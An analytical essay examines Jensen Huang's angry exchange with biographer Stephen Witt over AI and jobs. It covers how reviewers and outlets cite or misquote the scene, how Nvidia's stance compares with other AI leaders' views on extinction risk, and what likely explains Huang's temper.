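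Amodei called open source a "red herring", because publishing a large language model doesn't make it any less opaque. His objection bears on Huang's first reason, because if engineers understood what their models had learned, outsiders could find the dangers in a published model by inspecting it. Outsiders can't yet do this reliably, so publishing a model lets more people test it but doesn't reveal everything it might do.

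Huang's and Amodei's views are closer than the insults suggest. Both expect AI to transform medicine, and both say that companies can and should make it safe. They differ mainly over whether the industry will do so without new laws. In May 2026 Huang told Quick that Anthropic was "an incredible company", and that he and Amodei could disagree and still work together.

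## How the episode is cited as evidence about the industry

Few people who have written about Witt's book mention that Huang screamed at him, and fewer use the scene to argue anything about the AI industry. Of the four reviews and one podcast page discussed below, only the review in the Claremont Review quotes the outburst, and only it draws a lesson about tech leaders in general. That lesson is weak, because the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly endorsed the concern Huang dismisses. The scene is better evidence about Huang himself, though his anger has several plausible explanations.

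### Who uses the scene, and for what

Readers can check the quotations against Witt's own account in the extract published by Air Mail. Witt asks what new jobs AI might create, as opposed to destroy, and Huang goes pale and is soon yelling. The extract also includes the 20-minute dressing-down and the frozen press staff, so TWiT's AI-written summary is not the only source for those details.

The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books writes that Huang "explodes in frustration" when Witt confronts him about what AI will do to society, which is a fair description. The reviewer quotes him saying "This cannot be a ridiculous sci-fi story" and that Nvidia's people are serious people doing serious work, and both lines match the extract. In the review, Huang also calls himself a serious person, which isn't in the extract and probably comes from the full book. The reviewer has Huang saying all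 this to Witt, but in the extract he gestures at his press staff partway through and asks whether they understand, so he was lecturing them as well.

The reviewer then suggests that Huang's reaction "perhaps" reflects the "single-mindedness with which tech innovators pursue their aims". This is the clearest case of someone generalizing from Huang's anger to a whole class of people, though the claim is tentative. AI risk isn't the review's main subject, and it soon turns to chip sales to China and whether men like Huang will put America first.

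Peter McCluskey's *Book review* doesn't quote the outburst, and its claims are about Huang, not the industry. McCluskey thinks Huang has said too little for anyone to infer his reasons, and guesses that he mostly reasons from what is good for his business. He predicts that Huang would think hard about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) if worries about it began to hurt Nvidia, but can't tell whether Huang would then try to solve the problem or try to convince the world not to worry. So far, at least in public, Huang has put more effort into convincing the world not to worry.

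John Hawkins, head of the Canberra School of Government, reviewed the book for The Conversation in June 2025, and Stuff republished the review. He is inclined to agree with Huang that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, but thinks the possibility deserves more consideration than Huang gives it. Hawkins mentions that Huang shouts at employees, yet finds him "as grounded as a centibillionaire could be". He does not mention that Huang also shouted at Witt when they argued about AI.

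Leslie's (2025) New Statesman review, *Jensen Huang*, leaves out the scene and the argument about AI risk. Leslie contrasts Huang with stranger tech billionaires and counts it in his favour that he has not yet offered any theories about the apocalypse.

The strongest claim about Huang's opinion is on the podcast page from December 2025, where the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy tells listeners that he believes there is "zero risk in developing superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The page doesn't mention the outburst or quote Huang. The phrase is probably based on Witt's own summary of Huang's position in the book, which also used "zero". Earlier that month, Huang had told Joe Rogan that he didn't think anybody really knew where AI would lead.

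TWiT did the reverse, keeping the tirade but dropping the question about AI, which made the scene a story about a boss with a terrible temper. Most people who draw on the book therefore cite either Huang's shouting or his opinion, and very few connect the two.

### The Oppenheimer question and other mix-ups

According to the Air Mail extract, an unnamed journalist at a press conference shortly before the last interview asked Huang whether he was the new Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Huang replied that Oppenheimer was building a bomb and "We're not doing that." Witt mentions the question as a sign that people were becoming more critical of Huang, and it played no direct part in the outburst.

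Hawkins correctly attributes the question to "a journalist", but he moves straight on to Witt's fears about AI, so a hurried reader could think the journalist was Witt. The headline, reprinted by QOSHE as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has been called the ‘AI Oppenheimer’*, is worse because it makes one reporter's question sound like a nickname.

Huang has also called comparing GPUs to atomic bombs "stupid". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, he said this in an argument about selling chips abroad, in which Dario Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

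These are the errors that matter most for anyone citing the episode:

| Source | What it has | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| QOSHE | Huang "has been called" the AI Oppenheimer | An unnamed journalist asked whether he was the new Oppenheimer |
| Stuff | "A serious person doing serious work", given as Huang's general description of himself | The Claremont Review places almost the same words in the outburst |
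| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | Huang believes superintelligence carries "zero risk" | A paraphrase, which should not appear as Huang's words |
| A reader's comment, October 2025 | Huang yelled at the idea that a calculator could make humanity extinct | Huang asked whether calculators would destroy maths, after a question about jobs |
| Some retellings | The outburst took place in the 2023 profile | It took place in March 2024, after the profile came out |

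### Does Huang speak for the industry?

Huang seems to speak for Nvidia, at least. The best evidence comes from a Senate hearing in September 2023, six months before the outburst, where Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, offered the company's perspective on AI. In his opening remarks, he described uncontrollable AI as science fiction (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally*).

When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how to make sure those fears never came true, Dally narrowed the claim. He said he meant only uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (a system that can do most of what people can), not autonomous systems more broadly, according to Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing, *9.12 SJC Subcmte Hearing AI Oversight* (2023). He also wanted humans involved whenever AI was used for something critical.

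Before Huang shouted "science fiction" at Witt, Nvidia had already given senators the same prepared answer politely. But the company was not dismissing every danger, since around the same time it announced support for the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which include testing products for safety before release and protecting models from hackers and insiders.

Bryan Catanzaro's views are harder to classify. He expects AI to spread through the solar system and want to look after humans, which is optimistic but also the kind of speculation Huang says he can't stand. Nvidia's executives may be optimistic about AI for different reasons.

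Nvidia executives' agreement with Huang may also partly reflect his habit of losing his temper with people who contradict him. Dwight Diercks, a senior executive, told Witt that anyone who gets defensive under Huang's criticism won't be at Nvidia for long. Diercks was talking about mistakes at work, not AI risk, but employees at a company run this way are unlikely to voice much disagreement with their chief executive on any subject. Several Nvidia executives repeating Huang's view is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent engineers agreeing with him.

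Outside Nvidia, industry leaders have publicly treated AI risk as serious. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI laboratories, all signed it, endorsing an idea that Huang treats as a story from a film. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

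The statement did not represent the whole industry either. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories when the statement came out, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since people decline to sign for many reasons.

Signing a statement on AI risk also required little of the signatories, and the laboratories went on buying Nvidia's chips to build more capable systems. Witt thought Huang was offended by technologists such as Altman and Elon Musk, who in Witt's words "performatively decried the risks of AI" while they kept buying from him. If an industry's attitude is judged by what its companies do, Huang and the signatories look more alike than their statements suggest. But that argument rests on what the companies have built and bought, and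 Huang's shouting does not strengthen it.

The public disagreement has continued. In July 2026, when Huang was telling policymakers not to believe science fiction, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had been pressing Washington about AI's risks. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Coxon knew these people far better than most commentators do, but he had just resigned in protest, and he generalises about the industry at least as boldly as the Claremont reviewer does.

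Huang's opinion is important because of Nvidia's share of the chip market, but Witt doesn't present it as typical of the industry. He told WNYC Studios that the question of AI risk had "absolutely split the AI community". A year later, in the EconTalk interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) also published, he said that some of the other AI pioneers he had interviewed saw the technology less as a tool than as a dangerous new phase of biology.

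### Why Huang was angry

The obvious explanation for Huang's reaction is money. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (September 2026) that nobody could ignore that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting what he had already invested in. But Gordon didn't think Huang was merely being self-serving, and called him "genuinely a techno-optimist". He added that Huang would be more credible if he spent more time addressing people's fears.

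I find Gordon's combination more believable than either half alone. Huang bet his company on AI before most people took it seriously, so he didn't need a fortune from AI to believe in it. The fortune may well make it harder for him to change his mind. Russ Roberts similarly suggested to Witt that a man worth over $100 billion because of AI has strong emotional reasons not to think it will make people redundant.

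Witt suspects pride as well, because Huang had fought for years, largely alone, to make money from parallel computing, the method GPUs use, and now wanted to enjoy the result. McCluskey, too, doubts that Huang is driven by money as such, and guesses he cares about something more like market share.

Huang readily attributes other people's opinions to their interests. In the week that Coxon resigned, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. By the same reasoning, a chip seller has a strong incentive to deny that there is a problem, but neither motive is evidence of who is right.

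Financial interest is also a poor explanation of the shouting. Huang has the same interest in every interview, and he is calm in most of them. Shouting at the author of a book about his company also would not obviously protect its share price.

The scene itself better supports the view that Huang was sincere, because he argued while he yelled. He said that agriculture had brought the marginal cost of food (the cost of producing a little more of it) down to zero, that electricity had done much the same for light and fire, and that computers had done it for long division. Each time, he said, people "went off to do something else". He was exaggerating, since food still costs money, and he never named a new job, as Witt had asked him to. But he makes the same argument when he is in a good mood, so he doesn't seem to have invented it to get rid of Witt.

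Huang himself explained his anger as fatigue from having the same conversation over and over again. "That conversation is so old and I'm so, so tired of it," he told Witt. He had just spent four days giving presentations and interviews at Nvidia's annual conference, and Witt thought he looked exhausted before they started talking.

Repetition cannot fully explain the outburst. Witt had also kept asking about Huang's family, which Huang hated. When he asked again that day, minutes before the outburst, Huang gave short answers but didn't shout. In an earlier conversation, when Witt brought up Hinton's warning that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, Huang merely scoffed. He suggested that Hinton might be seeking attention for his own work, and asked whether a machine that recommends ketchup to someone buying a hot dog was "the end of humanity". Huang lost his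 temper when Witt asked about jobs, not extinction, which makes it harder to read the anger as a sign of hidden fear about extinction.

Huang also loses his temper over subjects other than AI risk. In *Nvidia CEO Loses His Cool at Tough Question*, Wilkins describes him blowing up at a podcast host over China and telling him, "You're not talking to someone who woke up a loser." Leslie, a reviewer, guesses that Huang's rages at his staff stem from a childhood in which other boys bullied him and he had to clean the school toilets, but Huang says the racism he met as a child never really bothered him. The best evidence about his temper may be a press officer's reaction to his last interview with Witt. The press officer laughed and said "That was nothing" when Witt joked that the interview had gone well.

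My best guess is that Huang, who was tired and has a habit of shouting, lost his temper because he was sick of the question and sure he was right about the subject. His financial interest probably helps explain why he is so sure, but not why he lost his temper that Friday.

A recording could change this assessment by showing how Witt put the question and whether Huang was already getting angry before it. So could seeing how Huang reacts when he is rested and someone new asks him about jobs. His calm answers to Rogan fit the idea that he was simply tired in March 2024, but he may also have stayed calm because millions of people were listening.

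Huang's preferred safeguard, in which millions of AIs monitor one another, would presumably require many more chips, so his support for it does not show whether he is motivated by conviction or commercial interest. Support for a safety rule that clearly reduced Nvidia's sales would be much stronger evidence of conviction. Private emails or board papers would also help distinguish the two, particularly if they showed him worrying about risks he dismisses in public.

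Finding no worry about AI catastrophe in Nvidia's files would prove less than it seems to. Witt reports in the book that Nvidia had made no plans for losing access to the Taiwanese factories that make its chips. Huang had told Deb Shoquist, who ran logistics, not to spend "one brain cell" on the problem, because she couldn't do anything about it. He may also consider an AI catastrophe not worth thinking about because nobody at Nvidia could fix it.
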